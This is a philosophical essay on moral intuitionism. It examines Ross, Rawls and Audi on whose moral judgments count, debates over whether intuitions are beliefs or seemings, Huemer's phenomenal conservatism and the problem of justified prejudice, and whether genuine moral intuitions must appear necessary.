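Ross was inconsistent about whose convictions mattered. Sometimes he appealed to the "plain man" and sometimes to thoughtful and well-educated people, whom he also called "the best people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross points out that this may weaken his case against his rivals. He criticises them for conflicting with the plain man's views, but if educated people may correct the plain man, a utilitarian can claim to be correcting him too.

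Ross may have taken the idea from Aristotle, whose works he edited and translated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought ethics should begin from the common opinions of people with wide experience of life and a good upbringing.

Ross's filter has some merit if, as he believed, the convictions of the best people were the product of many generations of reflection, which had made them sensitive to fine moral distinctions. But mistakes can also survive for generations, and in Britain in 1930 access to a good education depended heavily on class and sex. Comparing educated people's convictions and removing any contradictions, as Ross proposed, would leave their shared prejudices in place.

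His own theory also gives little reason to require education. To see that promises bind, a person needs maturity, attention and some experience of promises. An Oxford porter could have had as much of these as Ross, who was Provost of Oriel College when he published the book. Education would help more with convictions about whether an institution does more good than harm, since these depend on history and economics, but Ross had already classed them as fallible opinions. So by his own standards he could fairly require people to be "thoughtful", but the requirement that they be "well-educated" is mostly social.

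### Rawls's judges and their judgments

Rawls, the American political philosopher who later wrote *A Theory of Justice*, tried to choose his judges more carefully. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he described it as a mark of ideology to claim that one race, class or institution has a monopoly on the knowledge of justice. He wanted qualities that people everywhere can have to some degree and that help a person to find things out. A competent moral judge:

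- is at least normally intelligent;
- knows what an average person knows about the world and about the results of common actions, and also knows the facts of the case;
- is reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, keeping an open mind, and knowing and allowing for their own biases;
- has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, and considers each as carefully as if it were their own.

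The last quality is furthest from Ross's idea of education. A landlord who judges a dispute over rent has to imagine what losing a home would mean to the tenant, and schooling doesn't guarantee that he can.

Even competent judges make bad judgments when they are frightened or in a hurry. Rawls therefore used only their "considered judgments", which meet seven further conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for reaching this verdict.
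- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- It concerns an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
- The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their case.
- The judge feels certain of it.
- It is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
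- It is intuitive, in the sense that the judge has not reached it by systematically applying ethical principles.

The last condition prevents a circular argument. Rawls wanted to test principles by whether they match people's judgments, and the test would prove nothing if people had used those principles to make the judgments. He still allowed judges to think for a long time and rely on common-sense rules, such as keeping one's promises.

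Rawls's condition about actual conflicts excludes all hypothetical cases. He wanted judgments about problems that people had met before and had a chance to think about. By this standard, verdicts about the trolley, the footbridge and the surgeon would not count as evidence, and neither would Ross's verdict on the 1,001 units.

Once he had the judgments, Rawls proposed to look for an "explication" of them, meaning a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts. Matching the judgments counts in favour of the principles, but a judgment can still be rejected. Rawls observed that people often blame others for traits those others could not have changed by choice. When shown that this conflicts with the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they frequently decide on reflection that their judgment was mistaken.

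Rawls thought it irrelevant whether his judges' moral judgments come from an intuition of special moral properties or from emotional attitudes with psychological and social causes. He held that the objectivity of ethics depends only on whether a reasonable method exists for deciding at least some moral questions. He compared his project with the study of inductive logic, where people can work out rules for weighing evidence from the judgments of careful investigators without first explaining how anyone is able to make those judgments.

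R. M. Hare accused Rawls of intuitionism and subjectivism, and Peter Singer accused him of subjectivism and relativism. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls against both, replying that he relies on judgments that competent people agree on, not on intuitions as such, and that any argument in ethics has to appeal to agreement at some point. This answers the charge of intuitionism but does less to show that the judgments are true, since competent people might agree because they had similar upbringings.

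Rawls's conditions may also be less neutral than he intended. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, finds the outcome "more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed". Rawls's discussion of the Inquisition may be an example. He calls the inquisitors' proceedings unjust because no evidence of the kind that inductive logic accepts supported their belief that heretics increased the number of the damned. But he had already required competent judges to be willing to use inductive logic. An inquisitor who relied on revelation would not have counted as a competent judge, so the resulting principles could be expected to condemn him.

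Social bias could also affect who is judged to meet Rawls's conditions. He understood intelligence as the ability that intelligence tests are designed to measure. He admitted that his conditions were vague and relied on people's everyday ability to recognise "reasonable" or "impartial" individuals, but people may recognise these qualities more easily in someone like themselves. Still, Rawls gave a reason for each condition, so a critic can argue that a particular condition does not help anyone judge well. Ross gave critics much less to argue with when he spoke of "the best people".

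### Audi's four conditions

Audi, a contemporary American philosopher, has done much to revive Ross's kind of intuitionism. His conditions define what counts as an intuition, whereas Rawls's are mainly tests of a judgment's quality.

An intuition must not rest on inference, as other intuitionists agree. If a shopper reads that a brand of chocolate is made with forced labour and concludes that it would be wrong to buy it, her belief is not an intuition, because she inferred it from a premise.

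An intuition must also be fairly firm, though whether firmness is evidence of truth is a separate question. A man who half thinks it would be wrong to read his late father's diaries, but would drop the idea as soon as his sister disagreed, has not really made up his mind. Audi expects people to give up an intuition only for weighty reasons, such as a conflict with another intuition or with a theory they firmly hold.

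The person must adequately understand the claim. Someone who thinks "euthanasia" means killing patients against their will may firmly believe, without inferring it, that euthanasia is always wrong, but he has misunderstood the claim. Adequate understanding can take some reflection, including thought about particular cases and what the claim implies.

Finally, an intuition must be pre-theoretical, meaning it does not depend on a theory for its evidence and is not itself a theoretical hypothesis. If a committed utilitarian judges that the surgeon may cut up the young man because this would maximise well-being, her verdict depends on her theory, so it is not an intuition.

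Stratton-Lake objects that this last condition is redundant because an intuition already must not be inferred. The utilitarian inferred her verdict from her theory, so it fails that requirement. A theoretical hypothesis will normally fail it too, because it rests on some argument. He would keep only the other three conditions.

Whether he is right depends on what counts as an inference. Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, distinguishes a narrow notion from a broad one. On the narrow notion, a person infers something only if they consciously draw it from premises that they treat as evidence. On the broad notion, which Väyrynen takes from Nicholas Sturgeon, a person can infer something even if they are unaware of the premises and cannot state them. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think at once "There goes a proton". She has not consciously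 reasoned, but her belief depends on a great deal of physics.

After thirty years, the utilitarian might apply her theory without having to think about it. As soon as she heard about the surgeon, it would seem right to her that he should operate. If only conscious reasoning counts as inference, she has not inferred her verdict, and Audi needs the fourth condition to exclude it. If unconscious reasoning also counts, Stratton-Lake is right that the condition is redundant.

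The broad notion is a problem for intuitionists because it may turn many of their intuitions into inferences. But they have trouble rejecting it. Most of them hold that nobody can reasonably infer a moral conclusion from entirely non-moral premises. When someone seems to do this, for example by arguing that a remark was wrong because it hurt a colleague, these intuitionists assume the person silently relied on a moral premise. Sturgeon argues that intuitionists who count silent premises here should count them everywhere.

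One reply is that the broad notion of inference may cover too much, since it could count even ordinary perception as inference. Sturgeon grants that the notion must be shown to belong in a plausible theory of knowledge, and Väyrynen thinks it is too early to say whether it does. Audi's notion is closer to the narrow one. It has the advantage of matching what people can report about their own thinking, but for the same reason it misses the half-unconscious reasoning that Sidgwick warned about.

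### Is any moral belief free of theory?

The fourth condition might be impossible to meet if background beliefs always shape moral judgment. Kulp (2014), in *The pre-theoreticality of moral intuitions*, considers it the most problematic of the four but defends it. Roughly, a belief is semantically pre-theoretical if its meaning doesn't depend on a theory, and epistemically pre-theoretical if its justification doesn't. Kulp argues that moral beliefs can be, and often are, pre-theoretical in both senses. His opponents include the Cornell Realists, such as Sturgeon, who think that moral judgment relies on background theory much as scientific observation does.

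Kulp's argument depends on what counts as a theory. The word more naturally means something reasonably systematic that explains or predicts, rather than any set of background beliefs. If every such set were a theory, hardly any belief would be free of one. A seven-year-old who complains that her friend broke a promise is not relying on a theory in the narrower sense, so Kulp is probably right that theory-free beliefs are common.

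But people can absorb a theory without knowing it. A Victorian father might have been certain that making his daughters study hard was wrong, because he had heard the medical opinion of the time repeated all his life. So even if many moral beliefs are free of theory, introspection may not show a person which ones are.

### Can understanding justify a belief?

Audi's account of self-evidence is meant to explain how a belief can be justified without inference. He defines a self-evident truth as one that a person is justified in believing if they adequately understand it, and knows if they believe it on the basis of that understanding. Earlier intuitionists often thought that anybody who properly understood a self-evident claim would accept it, but Audi says only that they would be justified in accepting it. He can therefore admit that Moore understood Ross's principle about promises and still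 rejected it.

Analytic claims, which are true because of what their words mean, show most clearly how understanding could justify a belief. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" can see that vixens are female. But Ross's principle does not look like a definition. Most philosophers would call it synthetic, meaning that its truth does not follow from the meaning of its words alone, and McGrath's example about smoking shows that some synthetic moral claims need evidence.

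Audi answers that one concept can contain another even if the claim connecting them is not true by definition. The concept of red, for example, contains the concept of being coloured, yet nobody can define "red" as "coloured" plus some further feature. The concept of a promise may likewise contain the idea of a reason to keep it, although that idea is not part of a definition. Someone could then find that reason by reflecting on what a promise is.

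The comparison is helpful, but it also raises a doubt about the idea. Someone who denied that red things are coloured would not understand the word "red". Stratton-Lake points out that Sidgwick and Moore denied certain principles like Ross's without showing any lack of understanding. Audi can reply that what a concept contains is sometimes hard to see, and that a person can have a justification without using it. This is possible, but it means that Moore had a justification for believing a principle he had carefully considered and rejected.

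Stratton-Lake also doubts that understanding can justify a synthetic claim. If someone asks why you believe that promises create duties, it would be very odd to answer "because I understand it". He argues that such a justification has to be evidence, something that makes the claim more likely to be true, and people understand false claims as well as true ones.

Audi has since offered a richer account of adequate understanding. As Bedke explains it, a person who adequately understands a self-evident claim directly grasps the concepts and relations that help to make it true. That grasp would certainly give them a reason to believe the claim. But it involves much more than understanding a sentence ordinarily does, so it is harder to say that Moore adequately understood Ross's principle.

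Stratton-Lake thinks that understanding matters. He imagines a brain implant that makes a claim seem true to someone who understands it no better than before, and says this person has gained no justification for believing it. In his view, understanding helps by making a claim seem true for the right sort of reason.

His remaining objection is that Audi treats intuitions as beliefs. If the intuition that pleasure is better than agony is just the belief that it is, the intuition cannot justify the belief, because they are the same thing. A few beliefs can justify themselves, such as the belief that one has beliefs, but they are no help in ethics. Audi could reply that understanding the claim justifies the belief, but he would then have to answer the objection that understanding is not evidence. In more recent work, Audi accepts that some intuitions are states in which a claim seems true, rather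 than beliefs, and that such a state can justify the corresponding belief.

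## Is a moral intuition a belief or a way things seem?

Audi's original definition makes an intuition a kind of belief, but people can keep an intuition after they have stopped believing it. Philosophers often compare this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are the same length but one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. One line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured them both.

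The American philosopher George Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, describes a similar case from logic. According to the naive truth schema, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. But the schema leads to a contradiction for the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true. Bealer therefore does not believe the schema, yet it still seems true to him.

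In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), the American philosopher Michael Huemer considers a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should operate, but Huemer reports that even utilitarians admit that killing the patient seems wrong. If this intuition were a belief, they would believe both that the surgeon should operate and that he should not.

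People also have beliefs without intuitions. Bealer believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, though the theorems themselves seem to him neither true nor false. Similarly, someone might believe a complicated tax rule is fair because an economist she trusts has worked it out, without its seeming fair to her.

Huemer argues against the view that an intuition is an old belief coming back to mind. He says most people judge the surgeon and switch cases differently but have difficulty explaining why, so they are unlikely to have already held a theory that separates them.

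In *Intuitions Might Not Be Sui Generis*, Hunt is not convinced that intuitions are a separate kind of state from beliefs. He points out that some utilitarians lose the intuition against killing one to save five. He also notes that many beliefs, such as prejudices and smokers' favourable beliefs about smoking, survive strong evidence against them, and that people can hold conflicting beliefs. So when a utilitarian keeps the intuition, it may just be a stubborn belief.

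Some utilitarians lose the intuition, but one who keeps it without believing it is enough to show that an intuition need not be a belief. It is harder to show that she really does not believe it. But a smoker who believes that cigarettes won't hurt him goes on smoking and tells his friends not to worry, whereas she argues against her intuition and refuses to use it as a premise, which would be very odd if she believed it.

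Audi's later account allows intuitions to be either beliefs or conscious events, which he calls episodic intuitions. In *Intuition and Its Place in Ethics* (2015), he brings several conceptions of intuition together and compares intuition with perception. In ordinary speech, "intuition" can mean either a belief or an episode. Bengson observes in *The Intellectual Given* (2015) that people may truly say a colleague "has the intuition" that a certain claim is false while she is across the room laughing at a joke and nothing of the kind is striking her.

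Episodic intuitions also help with Stratton-Lake's objection that a belief cannot justify itself. Suppose a juror has almost enough evidence to be justified in believing that a witness lied. If merely holding a belief gave it some justification, she could make up the difference just by starting to believe it. Richard Foley devised a case like this, which Huemer discusses in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. The problem does not arise if her justification comes from how things seem to her, since she cannot decide how they seem. Dabbagh (2018) concludes in *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* that intuitionists should treat intuition, understood as an intellectual seeming, as more basic than self-evidence.

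### Is a seeming only an inclination to believe?

Some philosophers think an intuition is not a belief but merely an inclination to believe. Bengson gives two cases against this. In one, a professor is certain that everything is physical. It still strikes her that there could be zombies, beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. But she distrusts this intuition so much that she feels no inclination to accept it. In the other, a scientist reads decisive evidence against his theory of why the Rocky Mountain locust disappeared. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels inclined to believe it because he badly wants it to be right.

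Werner (2014), in *Seemings*, defends the inclination view partly by pointing out that something can mask a disposition. A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile, although it will not break if dropped. Likewise, the professor might still be disposed to believe that zombies are possible, while her theory prevents the disposition from having any effect. Bengson allows that she may have such a disposition, but argues that it would not be conscious, whereas her intuition is. *What Seemings Seem to Be* (2015) instead argues that seemings are conscious inclinations to form a belief. This view avoids Bengson's reply but has more trouble explaining the professor's case.

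An intuitionist who reviewed Huemer's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the comparison with vision fails. One line can look longer than another, but a correct sum doesn't look any particular way. The reviewer thinks someone who says an answer "seems correct" means only that they are inclined to believe it, and would take the remark back if they found a mistake. The reviewer therefore prefers a simpler principle, that people are justified in believing what they are inclined to believe until they find evidence against it.

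The reviewer is probably right about sums. But people who reject the truth schema, or think the surgeon should operate, often still say that the opposite seems right. The reviewer can reply that these people find the claim attractive while knowing that it is false, and introspection may not settle which description is better.

The scientist's case matters more for telling intuitions from mere reactions. If every inclination to believe gave some justification, his wish to be right would give him some reason to believe his theory. A landlord who is inclined to think an eviction permissible because he would profit from it would likewise have some reason to think so. Anyone who thinks that seemings are inclinations therefore has to say which inclinations count. The obvious answer is the ones people have because the claim seems true to them, but that is difficult to explain if the seeming is just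 the inclination itself.

### Huemer's definition

Huemer defines an intuition as an initial intellectual appearance. He uses "appearance" for any state in which something seems to be so, including perceptions and apparent memories. An appearance is intellectual if it comes from thinking about a claim, not from perceiving, remembering or introspecting. It is initial if it does not depend on inferring the claim from other beliefs. An intuition is ethical if the claim is evaluative.

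Huemer thinks that, by this definition, people have intuitions that enjoyment is better than suffering, that courage and honesty are virtues, and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime they did not commit. He also counts verdicts on particular cases, such as that of the surgeon, as intuitions.

He thinks that some other evaluative claims are not intuitive even for the people who believe them. His examples are that abortion is wrong, that the United States should privatise Social Security (its public pension system), and that it should not have invaded Iraq in 2003. If the Iraq war seems wrong to someone, that depends on their beliefs about how many people it would kill and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intuition still contributes, because they find it intuitive that killing is normally wrong, and intuition helps them weigh the deaths against the removal of a tyrant.

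Huemer does not explain which beliefs the claim about abortion depends on. A few pages later, he imagines a man who reports an intuition that abortion is wrong, and suggests that the man could compare it with other people's intuitions and with his own verdict on another of Thomson's cases. In Thomson's example, a person wakes up to find that music lovers have connected a sick violinist to her kidneys, and the violinist will die if she disconnects him.

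The two passages are compatible, since the definition depends on how a person arrives at a claim and not on its subject. A woman who thinks abortion is wrong because she believes that a foetus is a person and that killing persons is wrong has inferred her view. If ending a pregnancy simply seems wrong to another woman, though she can't name a premise, she has an intuition, unless she is relying on an unstated premise like the first woman's.

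Huemer considers whether such unconscious inferences produce intuitions. He replies that intuitions often conflict with people's moral theories, as the utilitarian's does, or go beyond them. This is a good reason to think that some intuitions do not come from earlier beliefs, but the second woman cannot use it to find out whether hers does.

### The principle that appearances justify beliefs

Huemer thinks that an intuition justifies a belief in the same way any other appearance does. According to his principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to a person, that gives them at least some justification for believing it, in the absence of defeaters. A person who seems to see a glass of water is justified in believing that it is there, but would lose that justification if their hand passed through it.

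The justification is stronger when the claim seems more obvious. Huemer changes the switch case so that the side track is empty and ends in a pile of sand that will safely stop the trolley. Everyone would turn the trolley in this case, including people who would not turn it towards the one man in the original case. Huemer thinks the verdict in the new case has more justification than the verdict in the original.

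Some philosophers object that people need a reason to think their intuitions are reliable before relying on them. Huemer answers that if this rule applied to every appearance, nobody could justify anything, since any evidence that perception, memory and reasoning are reliable would have to come from one of them. He sees no good reason to apply the rule only to intuitions.

He also has a more ambitious argument, which he sets out in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

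1. Apart from such things as wishful thinking, people believe what they do because of how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if the person holds it because of something that really does provide justification.
3. So if appearances provide no justification, no belief is justified, and that includes the belief that appearances provide none.

To support the second step, Huemer describes Henry, who understands excellent arguments for the theory of evolution but refuses to accept them. Then his tarot reader tells him that the theory is true, and he believes her. Henry had good reasons available, but his belief is unjustified because he does not hold it for those reasons.

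The argument does not show that phenomenal conservatism is true. It is meant to show that nobody could be justified in rejecting it.

One response is to hold that only some appearances justify beliefs. The American epistemologist Laurence BonJour accepts intuition and introspection as sources of justification but not perception. Huemer replies that such a restriction must rest on a difference that matters and that also affects what people believe. BonJour thinks, for instance, that an intuition justifies a claim only if the claim seems necessarily true. Huemer objects that people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if they had no concept of necessity.

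The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Peter Markie's objection that a condition can be necessary for justification without being the person's reason for the belief. Suppose a patient believes a diagnosis because her doctor told her. She may be justified only if the doctor is qualified, even though she has never thought about his qualifications. Similarly, an appearance might need a respectable source before it can justify a belief.

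Markie's objection weakens the argument, particularly as a defence of ethics. A critic can trust perception and logical intuition but not moral intuition, and reject Huemer's principle on the basis of the appearances she does trust, without defeating her own position. Huemer can still ask why she accepts the intuition that nothing is both entirely red and entirely green but gives no weight to the intuition that suffering is worse than enjoyment. She needs an answer, which might appeal to moral disagreement or to the causes of moral intuitions.

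### Bealer's explanation

Bealer also holds that intuitions are seemings, and he thinks this kind of seeming cannot be reduced to any other state of mind. He means a conscious event, such as what happens when someone wonders whether "not both P and Q" amounts to "either not P or not Q". At first the claim seems neither true nor false, and then suddenly it seems true. Bealer also requires that the claim seem necessary, which excludes many everyday convictions.

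In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer (1998) contrasts an intuition with a hunch about which hand is holding a coin. The hunch disappears once the hand opens, whereas the truth schema still seems true to people who know it is false. He also argues that intuitions are less "plastic" than beliefs. Authority, cajoling or intimidation can get a person to believe almost anything for a while, but these pressures seldom change how a claim seems.

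Hunt doubts that resistance to change distinguishes intuitions from beliefs. Teachers often have to coax students into having the standard intuition about a philosophical example, and experiments have found that the order and wording of cases affect reported intuitions. Some beliefs are also very hard to shift, such as the belief that other people have minds. Bealer claims only that intuitions as a group resist pressure better than beliefs do. But as Hunt points out, we cannot use a difference between groups to determine whether a particular conviction is an unusually firm belief or an unusually weak intuition.

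Even if Bealer is right about what intuitions are like, he still has to explain why they are evidence. He does not think reliability is enough. He imagines a creature whose guesses about very difficult mathematics are always right because, without its knowledge, other beings influence them by telepathy. When the creature guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it has no evidence for the theorem.

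Bealer concludes that intuitions have a necessary connection with the truth. He proposes that if thinkers in sufficiently good cognitive conditions (enough intelligence, attention, memory and so on) worked their intuitions into a systematic theory, the theory would correctly identify most of those intuitions as true or false. He thinks actual people come close to these conditions only for fairly simple claims. For harder questions, they may need to cooperate over generations, and he leaves open whether they will ever get close enough.

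Bealer explains the connection by what it takes to understand a concept fully. Suppose a woman starts using the word "multigon" in her private journal. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, but has never considered whether it applies to triangles or rectangles. She means something definite by it, either any closed figure with straight sides or only such figures with at least five sides. One day she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. If she is attentive and understands the question, the answer will seem to her to be yes if she has the broad concept and no if she has the narrow one. If her intuition went the wrong way, he thinks, we should say that she had no definite concept after all or that something was wrong with her thinking.

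This is persuasive about multigons, because only the woman's own use of the word determines what it means. It is less clear that wrongness is like this. If Moore and Ross shared a concept of duty, then on Bealer's account at least one of them must have understood it incompletely or thought about promises in poor conditions. As with Ross's requirement of mental maturity, there is little besides their answers to show which of them it was.

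Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, argues that Bealer's theory of concepts has serious problems. Even if the theory were correct, he adds, it would not follow that people can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on their intuitions. Bealer does not think an experiment could refute the connection between intuition and truth, since human beings may never have been in the right conditions. For the same reason, experience cannot do much to confirm it.

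### Which reactions count as intuitions?

Many of the states that Sidgwick warned about do not count as intuitions under these definitions. Impulses and vague feelings do not count because no claim seems true to the person who has them. A rule that a person merely remembers hearing is not an intuition either. Similarly, Bealer remembers that 25 × 25 = 625, but it does not seem true to him. Wishful inclinations and consciously inferred conclusions also do not count.

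Bealer also excludes inclinations that are simply built into the brain. If scientists altered a man's brain so that he felt inclined to believe that gold has atomic number 79, he still would not intuit that it does. Bealer compares this to the inclination to regard other races as inferior, which some social theorists have suggested is "hardwired".

But a hasty verdict can count as an intuition if the claim seems true to the person, even for a moment. BonJour would give weight only to intuitions that follow reasonably careful thought. Huemer leaves this requirement out of his principle because he thinks people already have a defeater for careless judgments, since they know that carelessness leads to mistakes. On his view, if they discovered that thinking longer made their judgments worse, they should trust the quick ones instead.

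On Huemer's definition, a familiar opinion counts as an intuition if it seems true when the person thinks about it, and they are not merely remembering that everybody says it. A conclusion reached by half-unconscious reasoning does not count, but people may be unable to recognise such reasoning in themselves. A prejudice can count, though Bealer's requirement that the claim seem necessary would exclude some prejudices.

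### Can a prejudice be justified?

If a slave-owner has thought for himself and it still seems to him that some people are fit to be owned, he has an intuition by Huemer's definition. According to phenomenal conservatism, he also has some justification for his belief unless he has a defeater. The philosopher Michael Tooley objects with a more extreme case, in which it simply seems to someone that one religion is true and that he should kill everybody who rejects it. Littlejohn (2011) argues in *Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism* that the reasons for accepting phenomenal conservatism commit its defenders to condoning abhorrent behaviour, and that they can avoid this only by undermining their own case for the principle.

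Huemer accepts that people could have some justification for terrible beliefs, just as a person who looked up and saw a red sky would have some justification for thinking it red. But he points out that actual fanatics have defeaters, or reasons that undermine this justification. They know that many religions conflict and that people tend to believe whichever one they grew up with. We can imagine a fanatic who knows none of this, but Huemer suspects that people judge him irrational partly because he resembles real fanatics, who are irrational. Huemer also says that some justification for a belief may not be enough to justify acting on it, particularly when the consequences are as serious as killing.

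These replies work fairly well in the case of the slave-owner, who profits from slavery, has probably heard of people who condemn it, and can see that his slaves want to be free. They work less well in the case of his young daughter, who has never met an opponent of slavery or wondered who benefits from it. On Huemer's principle, she may well have some justification for a monstrous belief.

Some philosophers are willing to accept this. *Prejudiced Belief*, on a Cardiff University blog, argues that some people may be justified in their prejudices, given the information around them. The writer suspects that philosophers like to call every prejudiced belief unjustified because this lets them blame the believer for the belief as well as for the harm it leads to.

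It is harder to accept that a person can keep their justification by remaining ignorant. If one slave-owner reads the abolitionists' pamphlets and another throws them away, the first acquires defeaters that the second may lack. Huemer can say that people should investigate beliefs with such serious consequences further before acting on them. On that view the second slave-owner acts wrongly, but he still has some justification for his belief.

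Another problem is that an unjustified belief can change how things seem. In an example by Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this belief makes his face look angry to her. If she does not realise this, then on Huemer's principle the look of his face justifies the belief that caused it. Defenders of the principle have tried to explain why this seems wrong. Matthew Skene suggests that Jill is irrational but her belief is not, and Chris Tucker suggests that she has justification but is still to blame.

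Moral seemings may be especially open to influence from earlier beliefs. A man whose father persuaded him that servants are lazy may find years later, when he has forgotten the conversation, that it just seems fair to pay them badly. Huemer gives less weight to intuitions that are more open to bias. But on his view, unless the man has some reason to suspect bias, his intuition still gives him some justification for believing that the low pay is fair.

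In *The Prudent Conscience View*, Besong (2014) rejects this part of the standard account. He agrees that some moral seemings justify beliefs, but thinks their power to do so depends on where they came from as well as what they are like for the person who has them. This view gives a better verdict on the man's opinion of his servants, but the man can apply it to himself only if he can find out that the opinion came from his father.

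## Must a genuine moral intuition appear necessary?

Bealer's requirement that an intuition seem necessary is easier to check than an intuition's origin. A man who finds it fair to pay his servants badly may never discover that he got the idea from his father, but he can consider the claim and ask himself whether it could have been false.

### Physical and rational intuitions

Bealer explains the requirement with a house. If someone digs away the ground beneath it, people expect, without needing an argument, that it will fall. But it does not seem to them that the house must fall. Under different laws of nature, it could stay where it was or rise. Bealer calls this a physical intuition. When people consider the claim that if something is true then its negation is not, it seems to them that this could not be otherwise. He calls this a rational intuition, and it is the only kind he treats as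 basic evidence in philosophy.

The requirement fits Bealer's view of what philosophers want to know. In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge* (1996), he says that a philosopher who asks about piety wants to know what piety must be, not what one pious man happened to do. His definition of intuition therefore excludes some sound beliefs. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, gives one of his examples, the belief that goods on sale far below the market price are probably defective. He counts this as common sense, not intuition.

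Bealer was unsure what it means for an intuition to present itself as necessary. He tentatively suggested that the claim seems both true and necessarily true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition describes two problems with a simple version of this idea. A beginner in philosophy may see that a claim is true without having the concept of necessity. Philosophers also rely on intuitions that something is possible, such as that someone could have a justified true belief that is not knowledge. On the simple version, it would also have to seem necessary to them that this is possible, which is an odd thing to require.

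The philosopher Joel Pust proposed a more exact version that avoids both problems. On his version, a person has a rational intuition if the claim seems necessarily true to them, or if it seems true and would also seem necessarily true if they considered whether it was. The disadvantage is that people cannot always tell whether they have a rational intuition by examining their present state of mind. They may first have to ask themselves whether the claim is necessarily true.

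### Price, Kant and Ross

The idea is much older than Bealer. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, argued in 1758 that the fundamental principles of morality are necessary truths that people know by reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019), he thought that not even God's will could change them. He argued mainly against Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who based morality on human feelings. Price objected that if they were right, creatures with different feelings would have had a different morality, no better or worse than ours. On their view, torture would not have been wrong if people had enjoyed watching it.

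Hume thought morality seems not to depend on us because the mind tends to "spread itself on external objects", so that people mistake their own feelings for features of the things they are looking at. If he was right, a moral claim could appear necessary to everybody without being necessary.

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that experience can teach us that something is so, but not that it must be so. So if we know that something must be so, we cannot have learned it from experience alone. He thought that moral laws have this kind of necessity, and that the command not to lie therefore applies to all rational beings, not just to humans.

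Ross (1930) made a similar claim about the principles of prima facie duty in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*. He thought these principles were part of the fundamental nature of "any possible universe in which there were moral agents at all".

### A principle, a story and a news report

Ross's principle about promises seems necessary to many people. If everyone on an island broke promises without embarrassment, the islanders would still seem to have a reason to keep them. If nobody there even expected others to do as they say, it would be doubtful whether the islanders made promises at all, so the principle would still have no exception.

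McGrath's claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke, by contrast, depends on medical facts. If tobacco were good for children's lungs, encouraging them to smoke might be a kindness. A person can discover this dependence by asking whether the claim had to be true. The same question can expose some of the half-unconscious reasoning that Sidgwick warned about, since a person who relies on an unnoticed fact may notice it when they imagine the fact being different.

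Only the prima facie version of the principle about promises seems necessary. Price saw that necessary principles might appear to allow no exceptions. If lying is wrong by its nature, for example, then every lie would seem to be wrong. He answered, much as Ross did later, that one principle can give way to another in a particular case.

A verdict on an imaginary case can also appear necessary, but only in a conditional form. It seems necessary that if any surgeon with five dying patients were in exactly the position described, it would be wrong to cut up the young man, but not that there had to be such a surgeon. Prichard's comparison with geometry, which Bedke quotes, helps to explain this. Prichard thought that recognising a particular obligation is like recognising that a certain three-sided figure must have three angles. The figure must have them because it has three sides, so every other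 three-sided figure must have them too. Similarly, if the surgeon's act is wrong because of the features in the story, any act with all the same features is wrong too.

This works only if the story is complete, because Ross held that whether an act is actually right depends on its "whole nature". Thomson does not say whether the young man poisoned the five patients. Readers assume that he did not, and some might change their verdict if they learned that he had. So their intuition is about the case with that assumption included.

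The words "exactly like this" raise a more serious difficulty. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So someone who makes a judgment about one case should make the same judgment about any case exactly like it. A utilitarian can say that any surgeon in this position must operate, and a slave-owner can say that it would be right to own anyone exactly like his slaves. Both verdicts can appear necessary in this form. The requirement becomes more demanding if people have to say which features they think make the act right. The slave-owner would then have to name the features that he thinks make someone fit to be owned, and ask whether it would have to be right to own his own children if they had those features.

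Seeming necessary is also different from seeming certain. Price thought that "Truth and right in all circumstances, require one determinate way of acting", even when good people cannot agree what it is. Wedgwood (2024), in *Pricean ignorance*, says Price held that we cannot know some fundamental moral truths, which he compared to mathematical ones. A mathematician can be sure that an unproved conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false without knowing which. Similarly, a bystander might think that the answer to the footbridge case could not have been different and still be unsure what it is.

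Verdicts on real events are different. Suppose a woman reads in a newspaper that a ferry captain sailed past a man in the water, and it immediately seems to her that he acted wrongly. For all she knows, a lifeboat had already reached the man, or the ferry was on fire. Her verdict could be false even if her moral principles are correct, so it should not seem necessary to her. Perhaps any act like the captain's in every detail would have to be wrong, but she cannot see this because she does not know all the details.

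It may seem necessary to her that if the captain could easily and safely have saved the man, and nobody else was going to, it was wrong to sail on. She then needs evidence that this is what happened. Bealer treats philosophers' real examples in much the same way. He thinks philosophers can usually replace an actual event with the claim that such an event is possible, without losing anything from the argument. He compares the relation between central and other philosophical claims to that between pure and applied mathematics.

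By Bealer's standard, then, the woman's verdict on the captain is not a rational intuition, however quickly it came to her. Many everyday moral convictions would fail the standard for the same reason. They may be well justified, but part of their justification comes from ordinary evidence.

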